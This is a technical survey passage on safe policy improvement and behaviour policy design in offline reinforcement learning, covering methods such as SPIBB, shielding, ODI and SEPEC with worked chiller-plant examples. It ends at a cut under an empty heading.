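A new policy that is clearly better in well-sampled states may fail a test of the whole policy only because the data are poor in other states. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for one-step decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. The method uses half of the data to identify a group of policies too close to the best one to rule out. It uses the other half to select a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the apparent best, and a trusted baseline can then decide those cases.

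Over many steps the choice is harder, because an action in one state changes which states come later. Importance sampling also becomes impractical, because the data it needs for SPI grow exponentially with the horizon, according to a result cited by Laroche and colleagues. The alternative is to estimate the transition probabilities and work with the resulting model. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) put an error margin around each estimate. The margin shrinks as the number of visits grows. All models within these margins form a set $\Xi$ that contains the true model with high probability.

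A simple way to use this set is to accept a policy if its lowest value across the models is above the baseline's highest. This test can reject a policy that is certainly better. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, both policies pass through a state whose outcome is unknown. The baseline earns 10 in one model and −10 in the other, while the new policy earns 11 and −9. The test rejects the new policy because −9 is below 10, even though the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in each model. Similarly, an unusually hot summer raises a cooling plant's energy use under any controller.

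Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies within each model and look for the policy with the best guaranteed gain:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \bigl(J(\pi,\xi) - J(\pi_0,\xi)\bigr).$$

This approach is called minimising robust baseline regret, where regret is how much the new policy loses relative to the baseline. The baseline itself has zero regret, so the solution is never worse than the baseline in any model in the set.

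The best policy may be randomized. Suppose one change to the existing policy gains 1 in the first of two possible models and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse. Either change alone has a worst-case gain of 0, but choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected gain of 0.5 in both models.

The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that assumes the model is exact for the actions the baseline takes, which is reasonable if the baseline is deterministic and collected plenty of data. In their simulations of customer behaviour on a website and of buying and selling energy with a battery, the approximation mostly outperformed the simpler methods, especially when data were scarce. Optimising the estimated model as if it were exact could produce policies much worse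 than the baseline. But the approximation fails if the baseline has some chance of taking every action because, as Laroche and colleagues point out, it then treats the whole model as exact.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

SPI with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, falls back on the baseline for individual actions and is no harder to compute than ordinary reinforcement learning with a model. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. If action $a$ was taken in state $s$ fewer than $N_\wedge$ times, the new policy must keep the baseline's probability:

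$$\pi(a|s) = \pi_0(a|s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_\wedge.$$

The remaining probability in that state goes to whichever well-sampled action has the highest value in the estimated model. The algorithm then evaluates the new policy in the model and chooses the best actions again, and it repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

Suppose that on hot afternoons the baseline runs one chiller with probability 0.1, two with 0.6 and three with 0.3, and that the logs contain few hours with one chiller running. SPIBB keeps the 0.1 for one chiller, even if those hours went badly, and gives the other 0.9 to either two or three. A variant can reduce the probability of rarely seen actions but not raise it. It has no proof of safety, but it did better than the original in most of the experiments.

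The theory shows how large $N_\wedge$ should be. For rewards discounted by $\gamma$ per step and returns of size at most $V_{\max}$, optimising the estimated model is safe if every pair occurs at least

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

times, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Take a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, a discount of 0.95, $V_{\max}=1$, $\zeta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The fraction equals 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, so each pair needs about 8.2 million visits. For all 100 pairs this makes 820 million steps, or about 7,800 years at five minutes a step.

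SPIBB's advantage is that it remains safe when some state-action pairs fall short of the threshold, but it does not lower the threshold. Its theorem has a constant of 4 where the earlier result has 2, so it needs four times as many visits, about 33 million, if the model predicts no gain over the baseline, and fewer if it predicts a gain. With such a threshold and a dataset of ordinary size, SPIBB would copy the baseline everywhere.

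In practice, researchers set $N_\wedge$ by hand, and Laroche and colleagues use values such as 10 and 20. For the grid above with $N_\wedge = 20$, the theorem limits the loss only to about 128 minus the predicted gain, although no return can exceed 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at these settings, and the evidence for SPIBB comes from experiments.

### Average results and the worst one per cent

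The main experiment uses a 5×5 grid with four directions of movement. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 75%, to each side with probability 10%, and backwards with probability 5%. The baseline scores 0.4 and an optimal policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy on it with each method, and measured each policy's true value. They repeated this 100,000 times and report the average over all repetitions and the average over the worst 1%, which shows how badly a method can fail on an unlucky dataset.

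Ordinary reinforcement learning on the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but it often produced catastrophic policies. More data did not reliably fix this, because the baseline rarely takes some actions. Even a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them, and a lucky example makes a bad action look excellent.

A method that subtracts a penalty for rarely seen actions was among the best on average, but on small datasets it fell below the baseline in the worst 1% of runs. It was also hard to tune. A penalty of 0.003 worked very well, but with 0.002 the method behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, and with 0.004 it became so cautious that it ignored the goal.

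The SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs and tied for the best average. The original SPIBB was slightly behind, and dropped below the baseline only with a low threshold and datasets of ten episodes. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe, but improved less. Its best results came with a permitted error rate of 90%, so the comparison provides little evidence of how it performs at the usual 5%.

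SPIBB's safety proof assumes that the baseline collected the data. When a random policy collected the data, SPIBB still did better than competing algorithms, but it was no longer completely safe when the dataset had at most 20 episodes and the threshold was 10 or less. Laroche and colleagues also built a neural-network version for a simulated helicopter, where exact states never repeat, so the count has to include similar states. With a threshold of at least 8, this version improved on the baseline even in the worst 10% of runs, while the same network without SPIBB was worse than the baseline on average.

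### Getting more from the same data

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) reduces the data SPIBB needs when several state-action pairs are known to share the same unknown probabilities. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square. Parametric SPIBB adds up the visits to all such pairs, so if 50 squares each have 20 examples of a slip or a successful step, each square counts as having 1,000. SPIBB's original proof still applies because the examples all come from the same distribution.

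They also remove actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy. If the best possible outcome of one action is worse than what another action guarantees, there is no need to collect data on the first. In tests with 1,024 random seeds, each technique reduced the data required by about two orders of magnitude on some of the problems. Each technique helps only when a problem has the structure it uses. Pac-Man had no shared probabilities, and three of the five test problems had no actions that this rule could remove. A more exact version of the rule took six hours to determine whether a single state-action pair could be removed.

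A drawback of pooling is that one unlucky estimate affects many states. On three problems, the worst runs performed worse than the policy that collected the data, and the shortfall was larger with pooling than without it. Engelen and colleagues point out that these losses were within the permitted $\zeta$. But with their threshold of 200 visits, the permitted loss in a taxi-driving problem was about 2,895. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the permitted loss from about 41 to 19. The thresholds were again set by hand, so saying that the losses were within the guarantee is a weak claim here.

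Most of this theory concerns fixed data and a finite list of states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends it to agents that use neural networks and keep collecting data. Each update uses the current policy as its baseline, and the theory guarantees steady improvement if the new policy stays close enough to that baseline. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, the paper's algorithm matched or exceeded established methods such as PPO.

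### A cost guarantee has to be added

None of the guarantees so far would stop the chiller plant from overheating. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) object that SPIBB guarantees approximate improvement over a baseline assumed to be safe, but does not limit how often the new policy enters a dangerous state.

Their remedy is a shield, a filter that removes risky actions before SPIBB chooses among the rest. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which states are the target, and which transitions are possible. From the data, the algorithm computes a range for each transition probability. For each action, it then calculates the highest probability of failing to reach the target safely that these ranges allow, assuming the safest choices afterwards. The shield blocks the action if this probability is above a threshold.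 It also removes blocked actions from the baseline, since SPIBB would otherwise copy them, and redistributes their probability among the permitted actions.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four problems, with $N_\wedge$ between 3 and 7. Shielding generally raised both the average and the worst 1% of results, especially with small datasets. On the largest problem, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. All four problems give a negative reward for unsafe states, so avoiding them also raised the reward. Shielding would lower the reward in problems where entering unsafe states increases it.

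The shield's guarantee applies to each action separately and does not account for risks already taken. Suppose the threshold is 20% and an action leads to an unsafe state with probability 10%, but otherwise leaves a risk-free route to the target. The shield permits the action every time, yet a policy that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of reaching an unsafe state. Galesloot and colleagues accept this to keep the computation manageable. Their improvement guarantee is also relative to the shielded baseline, which may earn less reward than the original one.

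*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) instead gives each signal its own SPI condition. It treats costs as negative rewards and requires that, with high probability, the new policy be at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline on every signal. The user also assigns weights that determine which signals to improve. A guarantee on the weighted sum alone would allow a large gain in one signal to offset a loss in another.

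In each state, their algorithm requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline on every signal in the estimated model. It also limits the size of the change:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\bigl|\pi(a|s)-\pi_0(a|s)\bigr| \le \epsilon,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is the error margin for that action and $\epsilon$ is a chosen allowance. Actions with little data have large margins, so their probabilities can change only slightly. In tests on 100 random grids with pits to avoid, the algorithm did worse than the baseline on at least one signal in fewer than the permitted 10% of cases, whatever the amount of data. Optimising the weighted sum directly failed often, even with large datasets.

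Satija and colleagues then used hospital records of 20,954 patients to study treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One signal measured survival, and the other penalised treatments that doctors had used fewer than ten times in the same kind of state. The table shows estimates for policies trained to improve survival only. The third policy uses high-confidence bounds from importance sampling for each signal.

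| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (baseline) | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival optimised without guarantees | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| High-confidence bounds on both signals | 66.0 | 13.4 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |

The policy without guarantees raised the estimated survival score by half and doubled the use of rare treatments. It recommended drugs to raise blood pressure in 562 of the 722 states where doctors usually give none. Its high survival score is hard to trust because the score is an off-policy estimate and the data contain few examples of the treatments the policy prefers. Satija and colleagues warn that none of the policies is ready for use. When they gave survival and common practice equal weight, Multi-Objective SPIBB raised the estimated survival score to 86.8 and lowered the rare-treatment score to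 2.5, so guarantees on both signals need not prevent a large improvement.

These conditions still compare the new policy with the baseline, which is a poor standard if it overheats the room too much. Satija and colleagues explain how to also enforce a fixed cost limit $d$. The algorithm takes the baseline's cost, subtracts the reduction the model predicts, adds a margin for error, and checks that the result is at most $d$. If the baseline overheats the room by 1 degree, the predicted reduction is 0.4 and the margin is 0.1, the result is 0.7, which is within a limit of 0.8. A margin of 0.3 would raise the result to 0.9, and the algorithm would have to return no solution.

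## Why another policy can evaluate better than the target itself

Running some other policy usually gives a more accurate evaluation of a fixed target policy than running the target itself, as a short calculation shows. Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, observe that researchers had generally assumed running the target to be more accurate whenever it is feasible. A badly chosen behaviour policy can still be much worse than the target, as the chiller trial showed.

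### The best behaviour policy for a single step

Consider an episode with one step, and leave the state out of the notation. The behaviour policy $\mu$ draws an action $a$, the environment returns a reward $r$, which may be random, and the estimator records $\rho r$ with $\rho = \pi(a)/\mu(a)$. The average of $\rho r$ is $J(\pi)$ for every $\mu$ with coverage. Its variance is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

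$$\mathrm{Var}_\mu(\rho r) = \sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)^2}\,\mathbb{E}[r^2|a] - J(\pi)^2 = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2\, m(a)}{\mu(a)} - J(\pi)^2.$$

Here $m(a) = \mathbb{E}[r^2|a]$ is the mean square reward of action $a$, which equals its squared mean reward plus the variance of its reward. Only the sum depends on $\mu$. Since the probabilities $\mu(a)$ add up to 1, multiplying by their total changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

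$$\left(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2\, m(a)}{\mu(a)}\right)\left(\sum_a \mu(a)\right) \ \ge\ \left(\sum_a \pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}\right)^2.$$

The two sides are equal when

$$\mu^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\sqrt{m(a)}}{\sum_b \pi(b)\sqrt{m(b)}}.$$

The behavior policy should therefore try an action more often if the target takes it often, or if its rewards are large or unpredictable. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves this rule for rewards without noise, where $\sqrt{m(a)}$ is the absolute value of the reward.

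Running the target policy $\pi$ gives a variance of $\sum_a \pi(a)m(a) - J(\pi)^2$. Switching to $\mu^*$ lowers this by exactly the variance of $\sqrt{m(a)}$ for actions drawn from $\pi$. The reduction is zero only if every action the target takes has the same mean squared reward.

In the chiller example, the rewards are exactly −10 and −20, and the target policy runs one chiller with probability 0.8. Multiplying each action's probability by the size of its reward gives $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ and $0.2 \times 20 = 4$, so the best behaviour policy runs one chiller two thirds of the time. An hour with one chiller then counts as $-10 \times 0.8/(2/3) = -12$, and an hour with two counts as $-20 \times 0.2/(1/3) = -12$. Every hour gives the true value, so the variance falls from 16 under the target policy to zero. This works for any one-step problem in which the rewards have no noise and all have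 the same sign.

### A steady action and an erratic one

Noisy rewards leave some variance that no behaviour policy can remove. Suppose a controller has two settings, both with a mean reward of 1. The steady setting always earns 1, while the erratic setting's reward has a standard deviation of 5. The target policy picks the steady setting with probability 0.8, so its value is 1. The mean squared reward is 1 for the steady setting and $1 + 25 = 26$ for the erratic one, so running the target policy gives a variance of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 26 - 1 = 5.0$.

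For the best behaviour policy, the products are $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ and $0.2 \times \sqrt{26} \approx 1.02$. Dividing by their total of 1.82 gives probabilities of about 0.44 and 0.56, and the variance is $1.82^2 - 1 \approx 2.3$. The erratic setting has a weight of 0.36, which reduces its noise's contribution to the variance from 5.0 to about 1.8. The unequal weights add about 0.5.

Wan and colleagues mention the same rule in a remark but omit the square root, writing $\mu(a) \propto \pi(a)\,m(a)$. Under that version, the variance is $\sum_a \pi(a)m(a) - J(\pi)^2$, which always equals the variance of running the target. The error does not affect their main method, which compares two policies and does not use this rule.

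| Behaviour policy | Share of erratic actions | Variance | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy | 20% | 5.0 | 500 |
| $\mu \propto \pi\sqrt{m}$ (best) | 56% | 2.3 | 232 |
| $\mu \propto \pi m$ (as printed) | 87% | 5.0 | 500 |

The best policy takes the erratic action nearly three times as often as the target does. If that action's bad outcomes are hours in which the servers overheat, the more accurate trial is also more dangerous. Even though it is shorter, it contains more erratic actions, about 130 in 232 episodes compared with about 100 in 500 episodes of the target. The variance formula does not account for harm. In their 2024 paper on safety constraints, Chen and colleagues warn that a behaviour policy designed only to reduce variance could overheat a data centre unpredictably.

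### Counting later variance in earlier choices

When an episode has several steps, an early action also determines which later states the trial visits, and some of those states produce much noisier returns than others. Liu and colleagues show that the best policy has the same form as before, with the mean square reward replaced by

$$u(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(v_\pi(S')\,|\,s,a\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(S')\,|\,s,a\bigr].$$

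Here $S'$ is the next state, $v_\pi(S')$ is the target policy's expected return from there, and $V(S')$ is the variance of the weighted return from there onwards. The three terms account for the size of the expected return, the randomness of the next transition, and the variance from later steps. Because $V$ depends on the behaviour policy at later steps, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards.

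Suppose the target first chooses between two doors with equal probability and receives no reward for the choice itself. The left door leads to a certain reward of 1, and the right door leads to the steady and erratic settings. Both doors have an expected return of 1, but $u$ is 1 for the left door and $1 + 2.3 = 3.3$ for the right, so the best policy goes right 65% of the time. Its variance is 0.99, compared with 2.5 for the target, and it takes the erratic action in 36% of episodes instead of 10%.

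Computing $u$ exactly requires the transition probabilities, which the operator usually doesn't know. Liu and colleagues therefore simplify by choosing the best action probabilities for the current step as if the target policy took over afterwards. Under this assumption, $u(s,a)$ becomes the target's mean square return after taking $a$ in $s$, written $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G^2|s,a]$. In the example, the simplified rule goes right 71% of the time and has a variance of 1.03, so the simplification adds very little variance here.

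### Rough estimates are enough

Finding the best behaviour policy requires facts about the rewards, and someone who knew those facts might not need a trial. In the chiller example, the rule uses the rewards of −10 and −20, and simple arithmetic on those rewards gives the value of −12. Hanna and colleagues find the same problem for whole episodes. If the environment is deterministic and all returns are positive, some behaviour policy gives the exact value in a single episode, but the formula for that policy contains the value.

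The operator can use a guess to choose $\mu$ without using that guess in the final estimate. The estimate comes from new rewards, weighted by the probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ and $\mu(a|s)$, which the operator knows exactly. A wrong guess changes the variance but introduces no bias, provided that $\mu$ has coverage and the operator fixes it before collecting the data it weights.

Suppose the operator guesses that the erratic setting has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 5. The resulting policy chooses that setting 44% of the time and has a variance of 2.5, half that of the target. With a guess of 10, the policy chooses it 72% of the time and has a variance of 2.7. But if the operator mixes up which setting is erratic, the policy chooses the erratic one only 5% of the time, and the variance rises to about 22. Rough estimates are good enough, but badly wrong ones can make the trial much longer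 than running the target would.

### Searching by gradient descent

Hanna and colleagues named this problem behaviour policy search and proposed the first method for it, behaviour policy gradient. It starts with the target policy and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the behaviour policy after each batch of episodes. If $X$ is the return of an episode multiplied by all its importance ratios, the gradient of the mean squared error is

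$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\left[-X^2 \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \mu_\theta(A_t|S_t)\right].$$

A step against this gradient raises the probability of the actions in episodes where $X^2$ is large. These episodes have unusually large returns, or are rare under $\mu$ compared with the target. As they become more common, their weights shrink, which keeps the search from going too far. The final estimate also includes the episodes collected during the search, because each one is weighted correctly for the policy that produced it.

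Hanna and colleagues compared 100 episodes from the final behaviour policy with 100 from the target on a 4×4 grid. The behaviour policy's episodes gave a mean squared error 85% lower for a half-trained target and 31% lower for a fully trained one, whose returns already varied much less. In another test, one action in the starting state ended the episode with a reward of 50. The search helped most when the target rarely took that action, since ordinary trials would then seldom produce the large reward.

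The search cannot reduce variance that doesn't depend on the actions. Hanna and colleagues give the example of a car whose rewards a random event sometimes multiplies by 1,000, whatever the driver does. The method also depends heavily on the step size, and one that is too large can lead to a worse policy than the target. Chen and colleagues (2024) note that the step sizes in the original experiments differ by a factor of up to 100,000 between tasks. Finding a good step size takes trial runs on the real system, which use up some of the data the method is supposed to save.

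### Matching the target's proportions

*Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) changes the behaviour policy for a different reason. Its method, ROS, chooses actions so that their proportions in the data match the target policy's, and takes the plain average of the returns without importance weights.

Over five hours, the target policy in the chiller example should run one chiller for four hours and two chillers for one. By chance, it may run two chillers for two hours, which makes the average −14 instead of −12. When such an imbalance arises, ROS makes the under-represented action more likely. In its purest form, it always takes the most under-represented action, so the average after five hours is exactly −12. For policies with many parameters, ROS starts from the target policy before each action and takes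 one gradient step that makes over-represented actions less likely.

Zhong and colleagues prove that, in a state visited $m$ times, the KL divergence between the data's action proportions and the target policy's shrinks in proportion to $1/m^2$ with pure ROS, but only $1/m$ with ordinary sampling. In tests on a bandit, a grid and two versions of cart-pole balancing, ROS had a lower mean squared error than both sampling with the target policy and behaviour policy gradient. ROS could also use 100 old episodes from a slightly different policy by collecting new data that corrected the overall proportions.

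Balancing the actions does not reduce the variance caused by noisy rewards, and in Zhong and colleagues' bandit tests the advantage of ROS disappeared as this noise grew. ROS gains nothing in the example with the steady and erratic settings, because both have the same mean reward and the variance of 5.0 comes entirely from noise. But when a trial starts without old data, ROS takes the erratic action about 20% of the time, as the target does, so it does not create the extra danger of the policy that takes this action 56% of the time.

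### Learning the policy from logs

The method of Liu and colleagues, called ODI for "offline data informed", learns the behaviour policy from existing logs before the trial begins. Liu and Zhang introduced it in a shorter conference version of the paper. It needs an estimate of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G^2|s,a]$, which looks difficult but follows from ordinary value estimation. If $G'$ is the return after the current step, then $G = r + G'$ and $G^2 = r^2 + 2rG' + G'^2$. The expected value of $G'$ is $q_\pi - r$, so

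$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G^2|s,a] = \underbrace{2r\,q_\pi(s,a) - r^2}_{\text{new reward}} + \mathbb{E}_\pi[G'^2|s,a].$$

The target policy's mean square return is its expected return in the same environment with a different reward. ODI runs a standard off-policy evaluation method twice on the logs, once to estimate $q_\pi$ and once with the new reward. The logs may contain fragments of episodes from unknown policies. The estimates are always positive, so the behaviour policy never excludes an action that the target takes, and the final estimate stays unbiased.

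Liu and colleagues also show that moderate estimation errors reduce the saving only slightly. If every estimated mean square return is within a fraction $\alpha$ of its true value, the saving at a given step falls by at most about $\alpha^2/4$ times the square of the average $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[G^2|s,a]}$ under the target. In the steady-and-erratic example, errors of up to 50% reduce the full saving of 2.69 by at most 0.26, according to the exact version of this bound. But the condition covers every action the target might take in every state, so it is hard to meet when there is little logged data.

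Their tests on simulated robots used 30 target policies per task and 30 runs per policy. The table shows how many episodes each method needed to match the accuracy of running the target policy for 100 episodes.

| Task | ODI | Behaviour policy gradient | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 81 | 91 | 103 |
| Hopper | 54 | 89 | 100 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 72 | 103 | 99 |
| Inverted pendulum | 35 | 95 | 90 |
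| Walker | 70 | 92 | 91 |

ODI also reduced the variance by 42% to 49% in simulations of matching customers to limited resources. On a grid with 27,000 states, it needed 540 steps to match the accuracy of running the target policy for 1,200 steps, and 420 with twice as much logged data. The other two methods needed 990.

These counts leave out the logged data, which only ODI used. The grid's logs were unusually good because they came from random actions in states spread evenly over the grid. ODI would learn much less from the repetitive logs of the rule-based controller that Luo and colleagues replaced. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) has since adapted the one-step rule for training policies by reinforcement learning from off-policy data.

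### Allowing for an inaccurate simulator

An operator without good logs may prefer to search for a behaviour policy in a simulator. If the simulator's transition probabilities are wrong, the estimate from the real trial is still unbiased, because the importance weights contain only action probabilities. But the behaviour policy may visit the wrong states too often, and the variance can be higher than expected.

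In their 2026 paper on robust data collection, Chen and colleagues look for a behaviour policy that does well under the worst plausible transitions:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega\in\Omega}\ \mathrm{Var}_{\omega,\theta}(X).$$

Here $\omega$ describes the transition probabilities, and the user chooses the set $\Omega$ of values to guard against. An inner loop changes the transitions to raise the variance, and an outer loop changes the behaviour policy to lower it. An optional penalty keeps the transitions close to the original simulator, so that the behaviour policy isn't optimized for unrealistic ones.

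They prove that after $n$ outer steps, the worst-case variance is within $O(1/\sqrt{n})$ of its minimum, plus the average error of the inner loop. The proof covers policies with a simple linear form, while the experiments use neural networks. It also assumes that the inner loop nearly finds the worst transitions, but the convergence result for that loop shows only that its gradient goes to zero, which can happen at a local maximum below the global one. The constant in the bound contains $C^{2T}$, where $C$ is the largest importance ratio at any step and $T$ is the number of steps. With $C = 1.1$ and 100 steps, this factor is about 190 million, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for long episodes.

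The experiments used three randomly generated decision problems, the largest with 30 states and 15 actions, and an inventory problem in which a shop orders stock under uncertain demand. Each result comes from 900 runs. One test evaluated each method under the transitions that were worst for it. Variance rose least for the robust method, and it rose more for behaviour policy gradient and ROS than for running the target itself. Tuning a behaviour policy closely to one simulator can therefore make a trial more sensitive to that simulator's errors.

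In another test, all methods faced the same altered transitions, and the robust policy had a lower variance than the target. But Chen and colleagues had chosen these transitions to be worst for the target policy, which gave the other methods an advantage. They left ODI out of the comparison because it learns from fixed logs. The results support the robust method for small problems with a usable simulator, but the method has not yet been tried on a real system.

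## Safe data collection measured against a baseline policy

The most accurate trial can also be the most dangerous, so an operator may want to limit the danger by using the existing controller as a baseline. The behaviour policy may then perform worse than the baseline while it collects data, but only by an agreed amount.

Wan and colleagues introduced this problem for bandits as Safe Exploration for Policy Evaluation and Comparison (SEPEC). The operator has a target policy $\pi$, a baseline $\pi_0$, and $n$ rounds in which to collect data. SEPEC chooses one behaviour policy $\mu$ before the trial and uses it throughout. A method that adjusted its policy during the trial could learn from early results, but it would need infrastructure that a company may not want to pay for before it knows whether the evaluation is useful.

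SEPEC estimates the difference $J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)$, since an operator who is deciding whether to replace the baseline needs to know that number. The safety constraint is

$$J(\mu) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,J(\pi_0),$$

so with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the trial must earn at least 80% of what the baseline would earn, on average.

### A floor under every action

The operator cannot check this constraint before the trial, because both sides depend on unknown rewards. Wan and colleagues therefore require it to hold for every possible combination of mean rewards $r_a$ between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to a simple rule:

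$$\mu(a) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_0(a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

If the rule holds, multiplying both sides by $r_a$, which is never negative, and summing over the actions gives the safety constraint. If the rule fails for some action $a$, the mean reward could be 1 for that action and 0 for all the others. Then $J(\mu) = \mu(a)$ and $J(\pi_0) = \pi_0(a)$, so the constraint fails too.

The floors add up to $1-\epsilon$, which leaves a probability of $\epsilon$ to distribute freely. Every permitted policy is therefore a mixture that follows the baseline with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other policy $b$ with probability $\epsilon$. Such mixing is already common, usually with the target or a uniformly random policy as $b$. Without earlier data, SEPEC searches this same class of mixtures, although Wan and colleagues say it searches a larger one. Its advantage in that case comes entirely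 from a better choice of $b$.

To choose it, SEPEC looks at the variance of the importance-sampling estimate. With $\Delta(a) = \pi(a)-\pi_0(a)$ and $m(a)$ again the mean square reward, this variance is

$$\frac1n\left(\sum_a \frac{\Delta(a)^2\,m(a)}{\mu(a)} - \bigl(J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)\bigr)^2\right).$$

The operator does not know $m(a)$, so SEPEC replaces it with the same upper bound for every action and minimises the surrogate variance $\sum_a \Delta(a)^2/\mu(a)$. Wan and colleagues prove that the solution has the lowest variance under the least favourable rewards. It also has the lowest average variance if no prior knowledge distinguishes one action's rewards from another's.

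The paper's example has three actions, with $\pi_0 = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5)$ and $\pi = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5)$. Both policies take the third action equally often, so its reward has no effect on the difference between their values. Without a safety constraint, the best behaviour policy never takes the third action and splits the rounds evenly between the other two.

With the constraint added at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the floors are 0.32, 0.08 and 0.40, which leaves a probability of 0.2 to allocate. The surrogate variance is $0.09/\mu(1) + 0.09/\mu(2)$, so extra probability reduces it most on whichever of the first two actions has the smaller $\mu$. All of the remaining probability goes to the second action, raising it to 0.28, still below the first action's 0.32. The solution is $(0.32, 0.28, 0.40)$.

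| Behaviour policy | Action probabilities | Surrogate variance | Safe for all possible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 1.13 | Yes |
| 80% baseline, 20% target | 0.34, 0.16, 0.50 | 0.83 | Yes |
| 50% baseline, 50% target (an A/B test) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| SEPEC | 0.32, 0.28, 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Best without the constraint | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.36 | No |

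If all actions have the same mean reward and the same noise, the surrogate is proportional to the true variance. SEPEC then needs 27% fewer rounds than the mixture with 20% of the target policy, and also fewer than the A/B test, which is not safe. The safety constraint still adds many rounds, because 40% of SEPEC's rounds go to an action that provides no information about the difference between the policies.

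An operator who wants only the target's value can replace $\Delta(a)$ with $\pi(a)$ and keep the same floors. In this example the solution is again $(0.32, 0.28, 0.40)$, with a surrogate variance of 1.23. Running the target would give 1.00, the lowest any policy can reach. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) proves a similar result for rewards of 0 or 1: if the operator knows nothing about the rewards, running the target minimises the worst-case error.

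### Loosening the constraint with earlier data

The floors protect against combinations of rewards that the operator may have good reason to rule out. Suppose the existing controller always runs two chillers and the target runs one chiller 80% of the time. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the floor allows one chiller in at most 10% of the hours. In the first chiller example, a behaviour policy that ran one chiller 10% of the time needed more than 2,000 hours of data to match 64 hours of data from the target. An operator who already knew that one chiller uses less energy than two would gain nothing from this restriction.

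Earlier data can supply such knowledge. SEPEC uses them to compute a confidence region $\mathcal{C}$, a set that contains the true mean rewards with probability at least $1-\delta$, and requires the constraint to hold only there:

$$\sum_a r_a\bigl(\mu(a) - (1-\epsilon)\pi_0(a)\bigr) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } r \in \mathcal{C}.$$

In the three-action example, suppose the data show that every mean reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The best safe policy becomes $(0.375, 0.375, 0.25)$, with a surrogate variance of 0.48. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, even the unconstrained optimum $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ is barely safe. In the worst case, the first two actions have mean reward 0.4 and the third has 0.6. The baseline's value is then 0.50 and this policy's is 0.40, exactly 80% of the baseline's.

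The region contains infinitely many reward combinations, so SEPEC starts with a short list of them. It solves the problem for that list, finds the combination in the region that violates the constraint most, and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until no combination in the region violates the constraint.

Earlier data help even more when the rewards depend on a context, such as the weather. They let the behaviour policy earn less in some contexts and make up for it in others, whereas without such data the floors apply to each context separately.

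Wan and colleagues also study linear bandits, where each action has a list of features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. A regression estimates the weights, so data on a safe action also help estimate the reward of a risky one with similar features. In their simulations of this setting, the safety constraint reduced accuracy only slightly.

The main bandit simulation had ten actions, 500 rounds and 100 earlier observations. Over 2,000 runs, SEPEC had a lower error than both safe alternatives, which were the mixture with the target and Zhu and Kveton's method, which collects data for evaluating all policies at once. It was also better at detecting when the target was superior, and its losses from breaking the constraint were negligible. A/B tests and uniform sampling were slightly more accurate when the tolerance $\epsilon$ was very low, but they were much riskier. Tests on images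 of handwritten digits gave similar results.

The safety result is less impressive than it looks because SEPEC also received a prior for each action's mean reward, centred on the true value with a standard deviation of 0.2. The rewards had a standard deviation of 3, so ten observations per action added only about 4% to the information in the prior. An operator with a wrong prior could break the constraint much more often.

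### A running total for sequential problems

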